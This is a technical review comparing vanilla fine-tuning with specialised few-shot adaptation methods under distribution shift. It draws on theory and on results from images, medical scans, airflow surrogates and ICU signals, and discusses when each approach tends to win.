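Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, offer a theory of when a small support set is enough. They study linear prediction with squared error in the *anticausal* setting, where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They chose this setting because unlabelled inputs can be informative in it. When the features cause the label instead, target inputs show how the features are distributed, but not how the label depends on them.

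Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of labelled target examples. In the worst case, a method that uses only target data has excess error (error above that of the best linear predictor) of order $d/n$. With 100 features and 20 labels, such a method has no useful worst-case guarantee.

Now suppose that the shift affects only $r$ directions, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. For example, a change of scanner might alter thousands of pixel values through a few underlying factors. The source data can then determine everything that the two distributions share, and the target labels have to determine only an $r$-dimensional correction. For a shift of this type, Ha and Chen's bound on the excess error has the form

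$$\frac{r}{n} + \frac{d}{n_{\text{source}}} + \frac{d}{n_{\text{unlabelled}}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $n_{\text{source}}$ is the number of labelled source examples and $n_{\text{unlabelled}}$ the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution. When both are large, only $r/n$ matters. Ha and Chen also proved a matching lower bound, so no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

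One of their examples has three features, whose averages differ between source and target. They first fit a predictor on the source data under the constraint that its average prediction must be the same for source and target inputs. This gives the coefficients $(47, 59, 71)/272$. The best coefficients for the target are $(68, 68, 68)/272$. The difference is

$$\frac{1}{272}(21, 9, -3) = \frac{3}{272}(7, 3, -1),$$

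and the direction $(7, 3, -1)$ can be calculated from the unlabelled inputs alone. The labels therefore have to supply only one number, the distance to move in that direction, instead of three coefficients.

Ha and Chen tailor a fine-tuning method to each of three kinds of shift. In an *additive* shift, hidden factors such as lighting or scanner effects influence both the features and the label. In a *sparse* shift, a few features change their relations to the others. In an *anticausal weight* shift, the label's effect on the features changes, and the method needs several source datasets to learn the directions in which it can change.

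They compared these methods in simulations with 100 features and 100 labelled target examples, plus another 100 for choosing settings. The method most similar to vanilla fine-tuning starts from the source predictor and penalises the squared distance from it. Early stopping has a similar effect in linear regression.

| Excess error in simulation | Source predictor | Penalised fine-tuning, 100 labels | Tailored fine-tuning, 100 labels | Target data only, many labels |
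|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive shift, $r = 5$ | 53.6 | 1.07 | 0.28 | 0.17 (2,000 labels) |
| Sparse shift, $r = 5$ | 1.82 | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.013 (2,000 labels) |
| Anticausal weight shift, $r = 4$ | 17.3 | 1.95 | 0.15 | 0.09 (2,500 labels) |

Training from scratch on the 100 target examples failed, with excess errors above 100 in every case. Penalised fine-tuning removed most of the source predictor's error, and the tailored methods removed most of what remained. But a tailored method helps only if it suits the shift. The method for anticausal weight shifts left an error of 54.6 on the additive shift, no better than the source predictor. Knowledge of the shift can also help more than labels. In the last row, a predictor trained on several source datasets and no target labels had an error of 0.84, lower than penalised fine-tuning with 100 target labels.

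The advantage of tailoring was much smaller on real data. Ha and Chen predicted the setting of a lamp from light sensors in a laboratory device, with 40 target labels for training and 40 for choosing the methods' settings. Across three shifts, the tailored methods had errors of 0.043 to 0.057, compared with 0.049 to 0.061 for penalised fine-tuning. The gap clearly exceeded the variation between runs only for the additive shift. When they predicted the dry matter of a new mango variety from infrared spectra, 60 labels reduced the error from 1.208 to 0.623 with penalised fine-tuning and to 0.619 with the best tailored method. The theory gives a good reason why few labels can be enough, but these experiments provide less support for replacing simple fine-tuning with a tailored method.

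Ha and Chen's analysis includes a case where target labels add nothing. If an additive shift affects only the features, and no hidden factor affects both the features and the label, the best target predictor can be determined from the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs.

### Retraining the last layer

Some distribution shifts leave most of a neural network usable. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that rely on a misleading cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. They asked whether these networks fail to learn what a bird looks like, or learn it but give it too little weight.

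Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original test images. A network that had seen no exceptions to the link between bird and background scored 94.0% on grey and 38.4% with backgrounds. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which might have supplied the bird features. But the researchers found similar results with networks that weren't pretrained, using composite images in which an easy digit in the top half was the misleading cue and a harder picture in the bottom half determined the label. Some of these networks scored 0% on the worst group even though their features still contained the information needed to predict the label. The main exception was when the digit was perfectly correlated with the label and the picture was very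 difficult.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) trains a network normally and then retrains the last layer on a small labelled set in which all groups are equally common, as they are in the Waterbirds target data. Building this set requires recording each image's group as well as its label.

| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, before | Average, after DFR |
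|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO, a leading specialised method, gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss, and needs group labels for the whole training set. DFR used group labels only for the validation set, and came close to Group DRO or did slightly better on three of the four datasets. Average accuracy fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups in that average by their share of the training data, where the misleading cue is usually right.

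Retraining the last layer can't repair features that mix the cue with the real signal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. They pasted patches into some malignant images to create the missing combination. The balanced retraining set had 240 images, 60 from each of the four combinations of lesion type and patch presence.

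| Accuracy on skin lesions (%) | Before | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

The network now missed far fewer cancers, but it raised many more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, and that group's accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. Under the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is the benign lesions without a patch, and worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 77.7%.

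Le and colleagues also examined individual units in the layer below the classifier. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new final layer still used some of these units. Because it is linear, it can change the weight of such a unit but can't separate the two signals inside it. This evidence comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

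### Why retraining the last layer helps

LaBonte and colleagues had reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help the worst group even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If that were right, the benefit would come from the two-stage procedure and not from information in the new labels.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that retraining the last layer helps because of *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average. The majority group would dominate this average and bias the classifier. Features of held-out images would not have collapsed, so a new final layer trained on them might find a fairer boundary, as far as possible from the nearest examples.

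They tested this on the same four datasets as Kirichenko and colleagues. Their measure of collapse compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread between class averages, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}} \, \text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would bring the measure to zero. It stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The new final layer was also still far from the maximum-distance boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. Hill and colleagues therefore rejected their own hypothesis.

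Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary network on the held-out images. Retraining the last layer produced significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. The retrained network's worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of an ordinary network trained on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. MultiNLI was a partial exception because accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size.

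The earlier gains on Waterbirds arose because the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original network had been trained with a poor class-balancing method, which left the retrained layer more room to improve. Another method, AFR, uses no group labels for training, but it weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $\hat p = 0.9$. Because the network does worst on minority groups, this weighting has much the same effect as balancing the groups. A few combinations of balancing methods still did better than any ordinary network, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular held-out examples may have mattered.

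The choice of examples matters as well as their number. In data where 95% of birds appear on their usual background, a random sample of ten images has a 60% chance of containing no exceptions. Such a sample would do almost nothing to help a model distinguish the bird from the background, whereas ten labels divided among the four combinations of bird type and background would help.

### Brain tumours at a new set of hospitals

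In medical imaging, a fairly small share of the target labels can provide most of the benefit. In *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization*, Zan Grande, Pitol and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one public dataset to outline brain tumours, then fine-tuned them on another. The datasets were BraTS 2020, with 369 scans from before surgery, and BraTS 2024, with about 1,350 scans from after treatment and from a wider range of hospitals and scanners. The researchers scored the networks by Dice, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas, divided by the sum of the two areas.

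On FLAIR scans, the type of MRI that transferred best overall, a network trained on BraTS 2020 scored 58.2% on BraTS 2024, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on BraTS 2024. Fine-tuning the first network on 10–20% of the labelled 2024 data brought it close to the second network's score, and further labels added little. This fits the idea that the network had already learned most of what it needed from the source data, although the experiment didn't test any explanation.

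These results use too many labels to count as few-shot. If the percentages refer to the training split, 10–20% means roughly 95 to 190 patients for BraTS 2024 and about 26 to 52 for BraTS 2020. Each patient contributes many image slices on which an expert has outlined the tumour.

There was less to gain in the opposite direction. The network trained on BraTS 2024 already scored 76.2% on BraTS 2020 without adaptation, close to the 77.3% of a network trained on BraTS 2020, and fine-tuning added about 5% Dice. If that means five percentage points, the adapted network did better than the one trained only on the target data, so that network's score was not an upper bound. The adapted network probably benefited from the source dataset, which was larger and more varied than the target dataset.

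## Comparisons with specialised methods on the same support set

Few-shot learning papers often introduce a way to train the source model together with a way to adapt it, so either could explain a better score. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues separated the two by adapting each of 25 trained source models, from four-layer networks to CLIP, with the same range of methods.

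The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets covering birds, aircraft, handwritten characters, rough sketches and traffic signs, among other subjects. Each task had five classes and five labelled images per class, and Luo and colleagues averaged accuracy over 2,000 tasks from each of nine datasets. They left out a tenth, ImageNet, because many of the source models had trained on it.

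The comparison covered eight adaptation methods. Six left the network frozen and differed in how they turned its features into a classifier, for example by comparing each query image with the class averages or by logistic regression. The seventh, partial fine-tuning, trained small modules inside the network (using the TSA method for convolutional networks and eTT for vision transformers). The eighth was vanilla fine-tuning.

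| Accuracy (%), five-way five-shot | Class averages | Logistic regression | Partial fine-tuning | Vanilla fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, mini-ImageNet labels | 58.54 | 58.26 | 64.14 | 65.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 78.96 | 79.57 | 84.07 | 84.92 |
| ResNet-50, DINO (no labels) | 78.30 | 78.72 | 83.64 | 83.20 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 80.65 | 81.13 | 85.60 | 88.48 |
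| Vision transformer, CLIP | 83.04 | 83.22 | 87.66 | 90.26 |

Vanilla fine-tuning had the highest average for 24 of the 25 source models. The exception was a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images with the DINO method. Partial fine-tuning scored 0.44 points higher there, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is better described as a tie. With only one labelled image per class, vanilla fine-tuning came first for all 21 models that Luo and colleagues tested, including this ResNet-50. On CLIP, it scored 74.96%, compared with 70.42% for partial fine-tuning.

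These results are surprising because a large network can easily memorise five images, and TSA and eTT were designed to avoid this kind of overfitting. Luo and colleagues give two reasons why earlier tests had favoured the specialised methods. The TSA and eTT papers used strong source models for their own methods but copied old fine-tuning scores that came from weaker ones. Earlier researchers had also used a single learning rate for the whole network. The new final layer has to learn from scratch, while the pretrained layers need only small corrections, and fine-tuning improved considerably when the pretrained layers had their own, much lower rate.

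Luo and colleagues' results on mini-ImageNet contradict their further claim that fine-tuning is always the best method. In this test, the target classes are new, but the photographs are of the same kind as in the source data. With five images per class, fine-tuning had the highest score for nine of 11 source models, often by less than a percentage point. With one image per class, it had the highest score for only six. Most of its losses were within the margin of error, but on one four-layer network it scored 51.87%, clearly below the 52.88% of partial fine-tuning.

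The choice of source model mattered more than the choice of adaptation method. Simply comparing images with class averages gave 83.04% on CLIP's features, while no network trained on mini-ImageNet exceeded 77.54% even after fine-tuning. The adaptation methods also ranked in nearly the same order for every source model, so a user can choose the model and the method separately.

Fine-tuning was much slower than methods that freeze the network. According to Luo and colleagues, a method that needs only one pass through the network usually finishes a task within a second, and a method that trains a linear layer takes several seconds. Full and partial fine-tuning take from several minutes to several hours, which they consider unacceptable for applications that need an answer in real time. The slowness is also a burden for researchers, since the benchmark here contained 18,000 tasks. It would matter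 little to a hospital that adapts one classifier once a year.

### Training one part of the network

TSA and eTT make small changes throughout the network. Lee and colleagues' *surgical fine-tuning* instead trains one block of neighbouring layers and freezes the rest. Last-layer retraining is a special case. Surgical fine-tuning can also train the first layers and freeze the later ones, contrary to the usual advice to adapt only the last few.

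| Accuracy on the target (%) | Kind of shift | Best part to train | Best part only | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | First block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | Feature | Middle block | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 89.9 | 88.0 |
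| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Closest to input | Embedding layer | 95.6 | 92.3 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Closest to feature | Last three blocks | 44.9 | 38.9 |

On every dataset, fine-tuning only the best part of the network scored higher than fine-tuning all of it, although the gaps on Living-17 and Waterbirds are small compared with the variation between runs. It also makes sense that the best part differs between shifts. Blur changes the pixels, so the layers that process pixels need correction while the layers that combine shapes into objects still work, whereas in CIFAR-Flip only the last layer needs correction.

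Compared with full fine-tuning, training the wrong part of the model can lower the score by more than training the right part raises it. On the tissue images, training the embedding layer (the first layer of a vision transformer) gave 3.3 points more than full fine-tuning, but training the last three blocks gave 4.8 points less. On the satellite images the order was reversed. Training the last three blocks did best, and training the embedding layer gave 36.0%, hardly better than the unadapted model's 35.5%.

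The size of the advantage also depends on the network. The Living-17 result in the table comes from a ResNet-50. When Lee and colleagues used a CLIP vision transformer on the same dataset, training one of the middle blocks gave 86.1% and full fine-tuning gave 77.3%.

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by adding random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, so that they knew where the shift was, and then training different parts to repair the damage. When the noise was in the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning and 33.7% for training only the last layer. The difference between training the damaged block and training the whole network was much smaller when the noise was in the second block (92.6% and 91.9%), and it almost disappeared when the noise was in later parts of the network.

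### Why training fewer layers can work better

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a two-layer network,

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx),$$

where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last layer and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. They assume that the network makes no errors on the source data.

Suppose first that the shift changes the inputs, so that each source input $x$ becomes $Ax$ while its label stays the same. If $A$ is invertible, a new first layer $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly:

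$$v^\top \phi(BA^{-1}\,Ax) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

A new last layer may be unable to do this. If the values in $Bx$ were all positive and $A$ reverses the sign of every input, the values all become negative. The function $\phi$ turns them into zeros, so every possible last layer predicts zero.

If the inputs stay the same but every label is multiplied by a number $t$, replacing the last layer $v$ with $tv$ corrects the network exactly, but changing only the first layer may not. For example, if $t = -1$ and the original labels and the weights in $v$ are all positive, the correct answers become negative, but the network cannot output a negative number with any first layer.

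These arguments explain why training the wrong layer can fail, but not why training both layers should do worse than training the right one. Training both layers can represent either solution, but it can do worse because a small support set leaves many solutions open, and full fine-tuning may reach a bad one.

A small example without $\phi$ illustrates this. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, but $x_3$ was always zero in the source data. The network has one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$, which the last layer multiplies by $v$. Source training set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $v = 1$, and left $b_3$ at its initial value of 0. Half of the target inputs look like source inputs, and the other half vary only in $x_3$. The support set happens to contain one example with $x_1 = 1$ and one with $x_3 = 1$, and the other inputs are zero in both.

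Training only the first layer raises $b_3$ to 1 and changes nothing else, so the network is then right on every input. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ as well. If the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_3^2$ stays at its initial value of 0, and training ends with a perfect fit at

$$v = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.19, \qquad b_1 = b_3 \approx 0.84.$$

But no support example involved $x_2$, so $b_2$ is still 1. For an input with $x_2 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, the network correctly predicted 1 before fine-tuning and now predicts 1.19.

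The last layer was already correct at the start here, so fitting it before fine-tuning, as Kumar and colleagues propose, would not have helped. Stopping early would not remove the error either, because $v$ begins to move before $b_3$ reaches its correct value. A third support example with $x_2 = 1$ would remove the error, because training would then make $vb_2$ equal to 1 again.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version for a linear network with one feature. The support set must be large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover the old ones. If there are $d_{\text{new}}$ new directions, first-layer training reaches zero target error with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when the number of support examples satisfies

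$$n > 10\, d_{\text{new}} \log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With five new directions and a 5% chance of failure, 185 examples are enough. Full fine-tuning on the same examples leaves some error at every point in training if the source inputs vary in more than 185 directions. The theorem does not show how large this error is, and it covers only shifts in which the correct rule stays the same.

On CIFAR-10-C, training the first block matched or beat full fine-tuning even with one image per class. Its lead shrank as the support set grew, and this pattern agrees with the theory.

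### Finding the right part

Users seldom know in advance which part of a network a shift has affected. The best-part scores in the table of shifts come from trying each part and comparing the results on held-out target images. This takes one training run per part, and the comparison needs its own target labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the choice within a single run. Their more successful rule, Auto-RGN, calculates for each group of weights the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights,

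$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

A high value suggests that those weights need to change a lot to fit the target data. The rule rescales the values to between 0 and 1 after each pass through the data and multiplies the learning rate by them, so some weights train at the full learning rate and others hardly change.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but its average gain was only 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 from training only the best single part of the network. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, below the 93.8% from training only the last layer. Their other rule, Auto-SNR, freezes layers whose gradients are noisy. It did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets and scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, presumably because it froze the layer that needed to change.

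Changing the optimizer had effects as large as the choice of layers. The table's results for tissue and satellite images come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every parameter. Lee and colleagues repeated both experiments with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, for both source training and adaptation.

| Accuracy on the target (%) | No adaptation | All parameters | Best part only |
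|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, SGD | 86.2 | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Tissue images, AdamW | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Satellite images, SGD | 35.5 | 38.9 | 44.9 |
| Satellite images, AdamW | 41.7 | 29.2 | 46.1 |
| Satellite images, AdamW, larger network | 50.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

On the tissue images, the source model trained with AdamW outperformed every adapted version of the SGD-trained model without using any target labels, leaving little for any method to gain. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning with AdamW made the smaller network much worse, which fits the argument in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* that optimizers of this family cause such failures on CLIP. With a larger network and higher-resolution images, full fine-tuning scored highest, but its lead was no larger than the variation between runs.

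Surgical fine-tuning is a strong alternative to the baseline when the user has few labels and can guess which part of the network the shift affects. Its advantage over a well-tuned baseline on a better source model is much less certain.

### Predicting airflow around new wing shapes

Full fine-tuning did better than partial training in a very different setting, predicting airflow. Engineers calculate the flow around a wing by solving equations numerically. This is slow, so they also train networks, called surrogates, to predict the solution. Each labelled example is a complete numerical solution, so labels are hard to obtain here too.

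In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on 254,909 solutions for one family of aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings. They then used 1,000 new solutions to adapt it to a second family. The target had two versions, one with the same physical model as the source data and one whose model also predicted where smooth flow becomes turbulent. Without adaptation, the surrogate's average error in predicting lift was 88% of the average lift for the first version and 94% for the second, barely better than always predicting zero.

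They also chose the 1,000 examples in two ways, taking either many flight conditions for a few aerofoils or about one condition for each of 851 aerofoils.

| Error in lift after 1,000 target examples | New shapes, few aerofoils | New shapes, many aerofoils | New shapes and physics, few aerofoils | New shapes and physics, many aerofoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source training | 0.0537 | 0.0453 | 0.0605 | 0.0528 |
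| Normalisation layers and head only | 0.0566 | 0.0478 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Added modules, network frozen | 0.0412 | 0.0353 | 0.0487 | 0.0464 |
| Second half of the network (decoder) only | 0.0399 | 0.0358 | 0.0493 | 0.0479 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0387 | 0.0329 | 0.0478 | 0.0421 |

Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in all four columns. Its lead over the next best method was 7% and 9% with many aerofoils, but only 3% and 2% with few. This part of the study used a single random selection of examples. Similar errors elsewhere in the paper changed by up to 6% when Pochinapeddi and colleagues averaged over several selections, so the two smaller leads could be due to chance.

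Training the normalisation layers and the head changed 0.05% of the weights and did no better than starting from a random network. Training only these parts should have been enough if the two families of aerofoil had differed only in the scale of certain features. The added modules recovered most of the benefit of full fine-tuning with the original weights frozen. When Pochinapeddi and colleagues attached the same modules to a frozen random network, the error for new shapes with few aerofoils rose from 0.0412 to 0.1117, so the modules relied on what the network had learned from the source.

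The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of method. For both targets, training the added modules on many aerofoils gave a lower error than full fine-tuning on a few. A user who can run only a limited number of simulations would gain more from varying the shapes than from using a more sophisticated training method.

Pochinapeddi and colleagues chose the stopping point for each run using a separate validation set of about 5,000 target solutions. The comparison is still fair to all the methods, but it doesn't show what is achievable with only 1,000 labelled examples.

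### Recent methods for large shifts in images

Two recent studies of image classification report good results for specialised methods, but neither includes vanilla fine-tuning in its main comparison.

In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) consider users who can't change the network, for instance because they reach it only through a cloud service. Their method, the MIV-head, trains a new classifier on features from several layers of the frozen network. It recalculates each class average for every query image, giving more weight to the labelled images that seem relevant to that query, whereas ProtoNet uses a plain average. The weighting should help when the frozen features represent some of the images badly.

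The tests compared the method with TSA and eTT, the partial fine-tuning methods that lost to vanilla fine-tuning in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. The tests covered 17 datasets, and every method used the same frozen or adaptable networks and the same 600 tasks per dataset.

| Average accuracy (%) on 17 datasets | Class averages | TSA or eTT | MIV-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 63.5 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
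| ResNet-50, DINO | 64.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 65.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| Small vision transformer, DINO | 70.1 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

The MIV-head performed best with three of the four networks. It also needed less than half the computation of the adapters, although with the ResNet-50 it trained nearly three times as many parameters as TSA (15.7 million against 5.5 million). Its computation was lower because its parameters lie outside the network, so the images pass through the network only once, whereas TSA and eTT send them forwards and backwards through it at every training step.

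With the first of these networks, the MIV-head fell furthest behind TSA on the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. It scored 84.7% and 74.9%, compared with 89.7% and 80.0% for TSA. Xu and colleagues suggest that the frozen features don't contain enough information about such images. If so, no classifier can recover the missing information, and the network itself has to change.

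These results can't be combined directly with those of Luo and colleagues, although both studies include TSA and eTT. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, vanilla fine-tuning beat TSA by 0.9 points in Luo and colleagues' study, and the MIV-head beat TSA by 2.2 points in Xu and colleagues' study. But the tasks differ in their datasets and in the number of classes and labels, all of which affect the gaps between methods. Xu and colleagues say that carefully configured full fine-tuning can do better than the adapters but takes more computation. It is not known whether the MIV-head would beat full fine-tuning configured this way.

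The other study, *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adapts CLIP to the four datasets that Guo and colleagues had used for large shifts. It compares LoRA with *prompt tuning*, which learns extra inputs for the network and leaves its weights unchanged. Earlier work on ordinary photographs had usually found prompt tuning better than methods that add trainable modules. In this study, methods that add modules generally did better than prompt methods introduced at about the same time. With five images per class, LoRA averaged 65.99% and MaPLe, a prompt method, 62.75%. A newer prompt method, StepSPT, was level with LoRA at 65.97%.

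Zhao and colleagues trace the difference between LoRA and MaPLe to the network's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of an image influence the result. On unfamiliar images, the element that summarises the picture attended mostly to itself rather than to the informative regions. LoRA changes the weights that control attention and could correct this, while MaPLe barely affected it. When they deliberately added noise to the attention, the features of different classes became harder to separate, which is good evidence that the mechanism matters.

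They then designed an add-on that uses the class descriptions to direct the network's attention. It raised LoRA's average from 65.99% to 68.01% and MaPLe's to 66.33%. Part of the gain came from longer class descriptions written by a language model. These alone raised LoRA to 67.10%, which is more than half of its total improvement. The changes to attention and to the loss added the remaining 0.91 points for LoRA and 2.52 of the 3.58 points for MaPLe, so the add-on did more for the weaker method.

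None of these methods solved the hardest dataset, the chest X-rays, where plain LoRA scored 24.44% and LoRA with the add-on scored 25.79%. Guo and colleagues had already reached 26.0% on tasks of the same size by fully fine-tuning a much weaker source model.

### Adapting hospital models with AutoAdapt

The AutoAdapt study tested full fine-tuning against a larger group of published methods. Wang and colleagues started from networks trained on recordings of heartbeat, breathing and other signals from one hospital's intensive care unit. They adapted these networks to identify events such as dangerous heart rhythms in another hospital's dataset, ALOTT. For each task, every method used the same 64 labelled patients, half of whom had the event.

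They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. They ran a second test on the MIMIC-IV dataset, where only one to six of the labelled patients had the event.

| Average AUROC over six tasks | ALOTT, 32 patients with the event | MIMIC-IV, 1–6 patients with the event |
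|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen network | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LoRA | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| Best of six published adaptation methods | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| AutoAdapt | 0.701 | 0.877 |

On ALOTT, full fine-tuning beat five of the six published methods and matched the sixth, LoraHub, which combines the predictions of several adapted models. The frozen network was almost useless. On MIMIC-IV, full fine-tuning lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the frozen network, and all the methods except AutoAdapt performed close to chance.

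AutoAdapt builds a collection of complete recipes rather than replacing fine-tuning with a different training rule. Each recipe specifies a source model, how much of it to update, how to sample the patients' data and which inputs to use. Full fine-tuning is one of the options. AutoAdapt cross-validates each recipe by training on some of the labelled patients and predicting the others, then combines the predictions of the more promising recipes. When there are too few patients for a reliable comparison, it uses a simple default recipe.

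AutoAdapt's lead of 0.046 over full fine-tuning on ALOTT is large but hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues developed AutoAdapt on this dataset, so its design may suit these tasks better than those at a new hospital. Second, the methods had the same patients but may not have had the same information about them. In four of the six tasks, AutoAdapt's selected combination used structured health records as well as the recorded signals, while the fine-tuning baseline updated the network that processes the signals. Some of the gain may come from the records. A baseline that fine-tuned the network and also used the records would show how much.

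The score of 0.877 on MIMIC-IV is harder to explain. AutoAdapt used only the recorded signals in this test, so health records can't explain the score. When Wang and colleagues paired four source models with four simple classifiers, the average AUROC of the pairs ranged from 0.505 to 0.626. A combination can do better than its parts if they make different mistakes, but this improvement is very large for so few patients. For predicting kidney injury, AutoAdapt scored 0.904 and no other method exceeded 0.508, with nine or ten labelled patients for adaptation and about 36 for testing. MIMIC-IV was also a development dataset. A test at a hospital that was not involved in the design would be much more informative than either of these results.

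The study's more dependable finding is that choosing the recipe with the best cross-validation score could do worse than keeping one fixed recipe throughout, because a few patients can change the ranking. A wide choice of methods therefore helps only if the user has enough labels to choose well. Lee and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to select layers automatically.

### When each side tends to win

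The number of labelled examples is the most useful guide to whether fine-tuning will outperform specialised methods. Luo and colleagues took one network trained on mini-ImageNet and adapted it to other ImageNet classes, which resemble the source, and to Quick Draw, a collection of rough sketches. On the ImageNet classes, fine-tuning had no significant lead over specialised methods with one or five images per class. Its lead grew as they added images or classes, and it was larger on the sketches. The total size of the support set mattered more than how they divided it among classes, so five classes with ten images each should favour fine-tuning about as much as ten classes with five.

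Researchers who used different benchmarks reached different conclusions because the benchmarks differ in support-set size and in the size of the shift. A mini-ImageNet task has 5 or 25 support images and a small shift. In the standard version of Meta-Dataset, the average support set ranges from 89 to 425 images, depending on the dataset, and most of the shifts are larger. The same method that freezes the network can therefore lead on mini-ImageNet and fall behind on Meta-Dataset.

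With only a few labels, the evidence is less consistent. Fine-tuning performed best with one image per class on Meta-Dataset, but brought no benefit on MIMIC-IV with one to six positive patients. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Luo and colleagues could also choose learning rates on validation data from many other labelled tasks, while a hospital with four positive patients has no comparable data. AutoAdapt excludes full fine-tuning when there are fewer than four positive patients, and requires additional statistical evidence that it helps when there are fewer than 20. For LoRA, which trains less than 1% as many parameters, the threshold for requiring this evidence is eight.

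Knowing where the shift occurs helps most when labels are scarce. If a hospital has bought a new scanner and little else has changed, it is sensible to try training only the early layers. Retraining the last layer is the natural choice when the labels have changed their meaning. When the location of the shift is unknown, full fine-tuning is safer than guessing which layers to train, because it can correct a fault anywhere in the network.

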